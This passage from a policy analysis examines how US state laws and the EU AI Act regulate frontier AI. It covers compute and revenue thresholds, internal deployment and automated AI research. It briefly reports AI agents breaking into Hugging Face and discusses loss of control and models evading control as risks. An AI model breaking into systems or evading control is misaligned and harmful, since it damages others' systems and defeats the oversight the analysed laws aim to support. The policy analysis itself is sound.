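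Drug trials are good evidence that a regulator can oversee a product during testing, before it reaches the market. But a trial clearly starts when the company first gives the drug to a volunteer, and the volunteers are an identifiable group to protect. The EU AI Act similarly defines "testing in real-world conditions" for AI systems as a stage before market entry, with a written testing plan and rules on informed consent. Internal deployment has no such volunteers, and the people at risk may be anywhere.

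Drug regulation is also little help with static compliance. A drug company has to sell the same compound it tested, or the trial results would mean very little. But an AI developer that had to keep its internal model unchanged would lose much of the benefit of using it.

A nuclear plant is a closer match in one respect. The operator runs the reactor rather than selling it, and the rules protect neighbours who may have nothing to do with the company. A developer has the same relationship with outsiders during internal deployment. But a reactor stands in one place, while Kwon and Casper themselves write that even the boundaries of an internal AI system can be hard to define, because it may call on other systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. Engineers also know which reactor temperatures and pressures to watch, whereas an inspector at an AI company would have no comparable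 way to measure how close a model is to a dangerous failure.

The pathogen rules fit METR's worry about theft best, because the US registration duty for Ebola virus applies to possession, whatever the laboratory plans to do. But the authorities can list Ebola because they already know what it does, whereas the developer of a new model has to test it to find out. A possession rule for AI would therefore need either a rough proxy for danger, such as the amount of computing power used in training, or a duty to test before the other duties apply.

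These precedents show that the law can step in before a sale. But they don't provide a ready-made trigger for AI, and in each case the regulator has a much clearer idea of what it is looking for than an AI regulator would.

### The case for the release trigger

Tying duties to release has practical advantages, which critics of the approach partly concede. Release is easy to observe because customers, journalists, researchers and competitors notice a new model, and if the developer's website has no transparency report that day, anyone can see the violation. Usually only the company knows when internal deployment began, and even it may not have an exact date, given the gradual start that Kwon and Casper describe.

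California's legislature evidently wants outsiders to be able to verify who is covered, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of covered models and developers with that aim. But these definitions rest partly on training compute, which outsiders cannot easily measure either. The legislature was therefore willing to regulate based on a fact that it would mostly have to learn from the companies.

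Attaching duties at release also limits the burden on research. Developers train and try out many versions that lead nowhere, and a public report on each would take time and teach the public little. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. The definition of "deploy" avoids one such effect by making an exception for outside evaluation. If sending a model to an independent tester triggered a public report, developers would have a reason to use independent testers less.

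In July 2025, committee staff at the California State Assembly quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly improve. The vetoed SB 1047 leaned towards early action, and its duties before training included being able to shut a model down. SB 53 kept some duties before release, but mostly as requirements to document and report.

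The other argument for attaching duties at release is that release gives many more people access to the model. A popular model has millions of users, and some of them will want to misuse it. A developer's staff is far smaller, and the company knows who they are. The EU Act's definition of systemic risk reflects this by referring to the effect of models on the Union market "due to their reach". If the main worry is that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, the risk rises sharply when the model becomes available to the public.

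However, the number of users is a poor measure of the other dangers. A foreign state does not need a customer account to steal a model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need customers to do so. How far the release trigger is justified therefore depends on which harm a duty is meant to prevent.

The transparency report combines two kinds of information that could be due at different times. Supported languages and intended uses matter only to people who can use the model, so it makes sense to publish them at release. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments cover dangers that may begin months earlier. A legislature could require those summaries at the start of internal deployment, but outsiders could then no longer tell when one was overdue, so the state would need another way to learn that the model was in use.

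## Who is covered: compute and revenue thresholds

State laws in California, New York and Illinois determine which companies they cover by the computing power used to train a model and the developer's annual revenue. The model's release determines when its transparency report is due, but not whether the developer is covered.

All three acts define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total number of steps. A computing cluster that performed 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, and has heavier duties, if it and its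 affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The EU's compute thresholds are lower and less rigid. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 operations indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. Developers can contest this presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or data set size, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

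| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The model is a frontier model | The Act presumes systemic risk |
| Can the developer contest it? | The definitions don't provide for this | Yes |
| Can the regulator add a model below it? | The definitions don't provide for this | Yes, by designation |
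| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
| How the figure can change | New legislation | The Commission can amend it |

### What counts as training

All three state acts count the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. They expressly include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why the later stages matter. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, developers were thought to spend roughly 99% of training compute on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to grow.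 A threshold that excluded these stages would have missed a growing share of training compute. California's legislature included them in SB 53, which it passed two months after the paper came out.

The cumulative count also suits internal models that engineers keep changing. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first stage and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, then starts using the model internally. The model is 5 × 10^24 operations short of the threshold. If engineers fine-tune it with 10^23 operations a day, it reaches the threshold after 50 days and becomes a frontier model on day 51, though nobody outside the company would notice.

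Running a finished model (inference) does not count toward the compute threshold. Yet reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, do better on many tasks when they have more computing power per question. When they wrote, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought inference was contributing about as much as training to frontier capabilities. They also point to o3-mini, the small version of o1's successor, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months and probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

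Inference matters especially inside a developer because staff can use the company's own cluster to run a model on a problem for far longer than a customer would pay for, or to run many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident, but the number of agents doesn't affect whether the underlying model is a frontier model under the state definitions.

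Other cases are harder to classify. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the state acts do not specify whether the compute for this synthetic data counts. The EU's guidelines count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to treat a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, or an experimental technique that uses a lot of compute and improves nothing. Two states with the same wording could answer these questions differently, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the answer that keeps it below.

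Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires much of the larger one's ability, could let a developer release a model without publishing any report. A company might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it for its own research, and distil from it a product that takes only 10^25. The larger model makes the company a frontier developer. But that model never reaches a third party, and the smaller one apparently isn't a frontier model, so the company wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for either.

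New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment removed that provision. A regulator could still argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the larger model, but the deletion makes that argument harder in New York. The EU adds the larger model's compute to the smaller one's when deciding whether the smaller one is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

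The earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also had a separate rule for companies that build on someone else's model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such rule, and its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads another developer's frontier model and adapts it for its own research using little computing power therefore probably falls outside the act, even if it removes the model's safeguards.

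### Coverage before release

The state laws cover frontier developers even if they keep their models private, so the criticism that a company can escape the laws this way is wrong about who is covered. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used or intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. New York's definition is the same. Neither mentions release, so a company is covered as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run.

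Illinois leaves slightly more room for argument. The General Assembly's text covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the required computing power, but does not mention intentions. A developer halfway through its first large training run could therefore claim that it has not yet used enough computing power to be covered. That argument would not work for an established developer that has already trained other frontier models.

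Kwon and Casper warn that unclear boundaries between exempt research and regulated deployment can let internal systems "evade obligations entirely". This warning applies to the EU Act, which has exclusions for research, but much less well to the state laws, which have no general research exemption. New York exempts the state-backed Empire AI consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, but not a company's own laboratory.

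Kwon and Casper's criticism of the individual state laws is narrower and more convincing. They acknowledge that California and New York both explicitly address internal use. Both acts require a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper also note that California has no register of covered developers, whereas New York requires registration. But New York's register covers only large frontier developers, so the state would still have to rely on a smaller company to say that it had crossed the compute threshold.

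In Europe too, the compute threshold can matter before release. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that plans to sell in the EU could therefore have to notify the Commission months before launch.

### The same capability for less compute

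A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If a capability takes C operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the same capability will take C / r^t operations after t years.

A model might need 10^26 operations to become dangerously good at hacking. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the estimate Stix and colleagues used in their report on internal deployment, the same skill would require 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would require 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. Both figures are well below the state threshold, and the second is also below the EU's.

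| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | About 40 months |
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |

Only the threefold rate comes from a published estimate. The twofold and sixfold rates are assumptions, included to show how much the result depends on the rate. Sixfold is roughly the rate if research went 1.6 times as fast as the threefold estimate implies, so it can represent a modest acceleration from automated AI research. An average rate is also a poor guide to any particular skill. The compute needed to train a model to hack could fall much faster than the compute needed for general performance, or more slowly.

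The calculation does not show that the leading companies will escape regulation. They will probably use the savings to train even more capable models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set today. A company that has trained one frontier model also remains a frontier developer under the California and New York definitions. Companies a year or two behind are the most likely to benefit, because they could match today's frontier models without ever crossing the threshold.

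An important model from a leading company could still fall outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose frontier model does much of the work to discover a more efficient design. The developer then uses that design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. They ask whether the new model should be covered because a covered model helped create it, and what should happen if people also contributed a lot to the discovery. The state definitions count the compute spent on a model but not the compute spent on finding its design, so the new model would not be a frontier model.

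This matters because the main duties concern frontier models. A large developer's framework must apply to its frontier models, and its summaries to the state cover assessments of their internal use. The company could leave the new model out of both, even if no other model or person at the company was better at research. In practice the gap might not last long, since a company with a better design has a strong incentive to train a larger version. But the smaller model could do a good deal of research in the meantime.

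The EU can respond to such cases by designating a model or changing the threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for an amendment. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than a third in three months, so even a prompt legislature would be changing the threshold after it was out of date.

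### A research company with no revenue

The $500 million revenue threshold creates a different gap, for companies that develop AI only for research. Such a company could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and use it to design the next one, yet stay below the threshold because it sells nothing.

Under the state laws, this company is a frontier developer from the start of training. It is not a large frontier developer, because money from investors ordinarily doesn't count as revenue. It therefore doesn't have to write a framework, send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, register in New York or Illinois, or pay for Illinois's annual audit. It must publish a transparency report only if it gives the model to a third party, which it doesn't intend to do.

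The company must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California also forbids it from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers. But the civil penalties in the state acts apply only to large frontier developers, so if the company failed to report an incident, it would break the law but not face those fines.

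The model is far above the EU Act's 10^25 compute threshold, and the Act has no revenue threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land, so the company could be fined even if it had no turnover. A better defence would be that it never placed the model on the Union market.

The state laws would treat the same laboratory differently if a large technology company controlled it, because they would count the parent's revenue, but they would not count the revenue of an investor without control. If the laboratory began selling access in February 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028, because the acts use the previous calendar year's revenue.

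New York's original test would have covered a company that spends heavily on compute but sells nothing. The New York State Senate's text of the earlier bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute in total. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, which made the two laws more consistent but freed such a company from the heavier duties.

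California's legislators had a reason to prefer a revenue threshold. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a young company with little income may struggle to pay for compliance staff. But revenue is a poor measure of whether a company is small in this sense if the company can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

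The act gives California a chance to fix this. It directs the Department of Technology to recommend a definition of large frontier developers that covers "well-resourced" ones, and a company with $3 billion in the bank would fit that description on any ordinary reading. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of covered companies among the design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

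Companies like the one in the example must be rare. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, with development costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and most companies need customers to sustain that spending. But the critics worry most about developers that use their best models for research and sell nothing, and the revenue test is weakest for those developers.

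### The complaint that thresholds cover too much

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that compute thresholds are too broad as well as too narrow. The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 figure in its 2023 executive order, and no model on the market reached it until Grok 3 did in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

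The compute threshold never had a strong scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models above it are especially likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended it as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. That bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so that ordinary models would not gradually come under the law as computing got cheaper. The current state acts have no cost requirement.

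Maldonado objects that risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties fall on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. This overstates the burden on small companies under the state laws, because only large frontier developers must write frameworks or undergo audits. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish what the California State Assembly's analysis describes as a high-level transparency report.

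The complaint is stronger for a large company's less capable models. By 2030, such a company might release a dozen models above the threshold, some far behind the frontier, and would have to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments for each. A company with over $500 million in revenue may be able to bear the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the regulators, who have few technical experts and could spend their time on harmless models while missing the dangerous ones.

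Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU's AI Act already does this in part, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A capability test would address the efficiency problem, because a model that could hack into a power grid would be covered however little compute it took to train.

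A capability threshold would also be harder to apply at the point where the state laws now begin to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability made the law apply, developers would have a reason not to look for one. That problem would be worse for internal models, because no outside researcher could find the capability instead. A legislature could avoid this problem by using compute to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide what else the developer must do.

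### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on a company's spending. Their sample text applies to any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount as an illustration.

The research company in the earlier example would be covered as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year, even if it had no revenue and had not yet trained a model. If the duties applied to the company's activities as a whole, they would also cover all its internal models, whatever their training compute. New York's old $100 million test would have covered a smaller company, such as one spending $300 million on compute, but only if it had also trained a frontier model.

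Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug manufacturers. A manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the drug itself. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so American law often bases requirements on the institution's size and type. An AI company's internal use of its models is more like banking, because staff can connect a model to new tools or give it new permissions at any time.

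Some dangers don't come from any one model. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test on its own, but staff could combine them. In another example, a foreign adversary steals a research method that the company failed to protect. A rule about the properties of models would not address the theft, but a rule about the company could require it to guard its secrets and vet its employees.

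The approach would also make it less important to decide when a changing model becomes a new one. The law could require a company to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It could also require the company to disclose major decisions between those reports. These rules would cover internal models even if they had no release or version number. The company would still have to judge which discoveries were major, so it would keep some of the discretion that Kwon and Casper criticise.

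Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields, for example by treating banks under common control as one. They also think an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. That is plausible for a well-known company, but a private developer's research accounts are no more visible to outsiders than its training compute. Someone would also have to decide how much of a technology group's spending on chips, data centres and engineers belongs to advanced AI research rather than to its other businesses.

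Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about another weakness, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. If efficiency improves as in the calculation above, a model that costs $1 billion to develop today could cost a small fraction of that within a few years. Even then, they would want special rules for the leading companies, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Restrictions on using or possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure.

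The state laws already combine the two approaches. Training a large model makes a company a frontier developer, its revenue determines the extent of its obligations, and the framework must cover company-wide matters such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law triggered by a model but aimed at the company could be a sensible intermediate step. A legislature could add research spending as an alternative to the $500 million revenue test, which would cover a company that spends enough on research but sells nothing, without changing the rest of the act.

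## Whether any legal duty starts when AI speeds up AI research

Duties under the frontier AI laws start with training compute, revenue, a release, a serious incident or a set date. None starts when a model becomes able to do AI research or when a company's research speeds up. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, since companies that sign it must consider a model's ability to do AI research when they look for risks.

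### What the legal texts contain

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reprinted in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), refers to effects on the Union market, public health, safety and society, but not to the speed of research. Recital 110 mentions models that train other models, but it is an explanatory passage and creates no duty.

Elsewhere, the Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could not rely on this exemption when using AI to speed up the development of commercial models, because that research is aimed at a product.

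The Code goes further. Its safety and security chapter, available on the website *AI Act Documents*, lists 14 kinds of capability that can be sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to automate AI research and development" and the capability to self-improve. Signatories use this list to help identify the risks a model poses. However, the Code requires every signatory to assess only four specific risks in any case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Automated research is covered there only as a possible cause of loss of control, which the Code says may emerge from models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

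Suppose a company that has signed the Code finds that its new model can design and run experiments without help. The company must consider whether this makes loss of control more likely. It must also have defined measurable tiers of loss-of-control risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company could make full automation of its research one of these tiers, but the Code doesn't require it to. If the model reached such a tier, the company could continue developing or using it only if it judged the risk acceptable. The company decides where to set the tiers and whether the model has reached them.

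The nearest thing to a duty triggered by faster AI research is the rule that a signatory must reassess its safety framework when it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate. One of the Code's examples is a material change in how the company develops its models, which would plausibly include handing much of the research to AI. But the example applies only if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risk from one of its models unacceptable, so faster research isn't enough by itself. The company must then review its own framework and fix any shortcomings, but it may continue its research in the meantime.

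The Code could also tell the European Commission's AI Office much about automated research. In its Model Report, a signatory must describe how it has used the model to develop other models. It must also outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months, including the use of other AI models. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally update the report at least every six months. But the first report is due only when the company places the model on the market. A company that keeps an equally capable model for internal use may therefore never have to file one, even if the model is helping to build its successor.

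Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If research speeds up, these estimated dates should become earlier, and the Office could notice this by comparing successive versions of the framework. This would be an indirect sign of acceleration, but only if the company's tiers and earlier forecasts were reasonable.

### California, New York and Illinois

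In SB 53's findings, California's legislature described a need "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research". But AGORA's copy of the act does not require a company to report how fast its research is moving or how much of that research AI does.

Under the act, large frontier developers define which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model evading control, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction. Automated research is not on that list, so a developer would need a threshold for it only if the developer thought such research could lead to one of the listed events.

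The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions. Illinois's SB 315 has the same kinds of duty and adds an annual audit, whose timing doesn't depend on how fast the company's research is going.

Automated research can trigger a duty under these laws in one indirect way, through a large developer's own framework. If the framework promises stronger security once a model can automate research, breaking that promise is illegal. The civil penalty for failing to comply with the framework is up to $1 million per violation in California, and more for repeat violations in New York. A company that never made the promise has no such duty, and one that did can withdraw it without the state's approval, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

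The state may also have trouble discovering that a company has crossed its own threshold. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

New York has more room to adapt. Its new office can make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer*, and the office's annual report must include any changes it recommends to the act. The first report is due in 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

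### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies have been more specific about automated research than the legislatures have. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies with thresholds for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels of capability in AI research. A model reached the "High" level if it helped every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The company then had to meet a higher security standard. A model reached the "Critical" level if it could do AI research fully by itself, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its leadership decided whether a model had reached either level, on the advice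 of an internal safety group.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds. One applied when a model had been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The other applied when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost. The framework recommended a security level for each and extended the company's safety review to large-scale internal deployment of such models. The company itself judged whether a model had reached a threshold.

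Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to strengthen its security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. A further threshold concerned a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capability. The chief executive and a designated officer made the decision.

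These policies show that companies can write rules about automated research, but can also easily change them. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. A statutory threshold would be harder to change under competitive pressure, but a poorly chosen one would also be harder to correct.

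### What a trigger could measure

A legal trigger needs a measurable quantity. The share of code that AI writes is the simplest, but it is ambiguous and a poor guide to the speed of research. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The company's own figure for May 2026 was over 80% of the code it merged, meaning code it accepted into its software. The figures don't contradict each other, but they may count different things. A law would also have to specify whether discarded code counts, since a company could discard nine out of ten experimental scripts that a model writes.

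Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to what a legislature would want to know, because it covers research as well as programming. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The index depends on a judgement about what counts as leading a task, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Anthropic published the figure voluntarily. If a legal duty began at 30%, the company would have a reason to rate borderline tasks lower or to keep a person nominally in charge.

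Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's goal, stated by Sam Altman, of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026". On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. A legislature that adopted this milestone would therefore have to decide how much human help a system can receive and still count as automated.

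METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks without help, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March. The figure comes from outside the developer, which is a clear advantage for a law. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer reliably measure the leading models. A 50% success rate is also too low for much unsupervised work, and a model that is good at long programming tasks may still choose poor experiments.

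A legal duty could instead start when a result is observed, such as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This would ignore automation that makes no difference, but it is hard to tell whether AI caused a speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is nearly a doubling. Yet Anthropic reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code until February 2025, so automated research can hardly explain most of the change. A legal trigger based on the overall pace might have come close to applying in 2024 for reasons that had little to do with automation.

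The same index shows no comparable change since then. In Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026, growth has averaged 14 points a year since September 2024, close to Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15. Anthropic's measures of automation rose steeply during that time. Perhaps automation hasn't yet made much difference to the models, or it has offset other factors that were slowing progress. The index can't show which explanation is right. It also covers only models that Epoch can score, so it would miss a jump in capability inside a company.

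| Measure | Value in 2026 | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic in May | The company |
| Share of research work that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August | The company, using its own models |
| Length of task that a model completes half the time | At least 16 hours in March | METR |
| Pace of progress on a capabilities index | 14 points a year, with no recent doubling | Epoch AI |

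The companies themselves produce the two measures that describe their internal research most directly. A regulator would have to accept these figures or be able to check the records behind them, and it would need staff to interpret them. In a statement published with the Code's text on *AI Act Documents*, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning developments at the frontier, and they recommended a technical foresight unit.

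### Less time for every other safeguard

The main argument for an acceleration trigger is that faster research gives every other safeguard less time to work. The deadlines in the laws stay the same, so models change more between one deadline and the next. If research runs at twice its earlier pace, a company makes what used to be six months of progress in the three months between summaries.

| Deadline | Interval | Progress in that time at double the pace | At triple the pace |
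|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use assessments in California and New York | 3 months | 6 months' worth | 9 months' worth |
| Updated Model Report under the EU Code | 6 months | 12 months' worth | 18 months' worth |
| Review of a developer's framework | 12 months | 24 months' worth | 36 months' worth |

The Code gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an appropriate period for most evaluations. If a company finishes a new model every six months, four weeks is about 15% of the interval. At three times the pace, a new model would arrive every two months and testing would take up nearly half the interval. At six times the pace, the next model would be ready about when evaluators finished testing the last one.

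Some safeguards might speed up too, since a model that can do AI research can probably also help write and run safety tests, and a company could test several models at once. But automating a company's laboratory would not by itself shorten the time that outside evaluators need to negotiate access or that regulators need to read what they receive, and legislatures may meet for only part of the year.

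This is a good argument for changing the deadlines, but it doesn't show that a law has to measure acceleration. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the pace of automation as one reason for regular risk reports. It recommends a report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, so a company that deployed such models three times as often would also report three times as often. According to the guide, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a report at the start of that period would have come well before the public knew of the model.

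Such a rule is simpler than one based on the pace of research, though the company would still have to decide when a model was substantially more capable. It would keep reports up to date but give no one more time to act on them. More frequent reports could even make it harder for evaluators and officials to keep up. Some proposals would therefore add a waiting period or special disclosures when a company begins to automate its research.

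### Whether the acceleration is real, and whether it is harmful

One objection to a trigger is that AI research is not yet accelerating without human direction. OpenAI acknowledges that people still set its research priorities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, using two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the models have since improved, but the results suggest that writing the code is no longer the hardest part of automating research.

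Amodei, by contrast, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This could be true if it means that models now do some of the work of building their successors, even if the process would stop without people. The steady growth on Epoch's index is better evidence against a rapidly accelerating loop than against the early stages of one.

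The objection is weaker against a rule that would apply only once research accelerates past a threshold no company has reached. A legislature could set that threshold in advance, as it might require a dam operator to write an evacuation plan for a flood that hasn't happened. If research never accelerates that much, the rule would require little beyond monitoring. Singer and colleagues, in their report on implementing SB 53, likewise treat recursive self-improvement as a potential future challenge that California will need to respond to.

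It is hard to decide how long a speed-up must last before a duty begins. A rule that required a doubling of the pace to last six months would apply only after the company had made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, or more if the pace was still increasing. A shorter period would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms, such as when a single good idea improves one model. A test of whether a model can do research may therefore be more useful than a measure of research speed, because the ability should appear before its full effect on progress. But the test would miss some cases, because a company might accelerate its research with many specialised systems, none of which could pass alone.

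Another objection is that faster research is not a harm. It could bring better medicines, cheaper software and better methods for making AI safe. Hiring more people or buying more computers can also speed up a company's research, and nobody proposes a special duty for hiring. The existing definitions fit this view, since the EU Act's definition covers effects on the market or on society and California's covers deaths or damage.

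This is a strong objection to banning automated research or fining a company for its speed. It is weaker against a duty to assess and report, because the law often imposes such duties on activities that are useful and usually harmless, such as vaccine research on Ebola virus. But the risk of catastrophe from faster AI research is less certain than the danger from a virus, and it depends on further events, such as a misaligned model gaining influence over its successor. None of the incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved harm of that kind. On present evidence, a legislature could justify asking companies how much of their research is automated and who checks the results. A fixed speed limit would be much harder to justify, because nobody has shown at what pace the other safeguards would fail.

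## Loss of control in the definitions and in the duties

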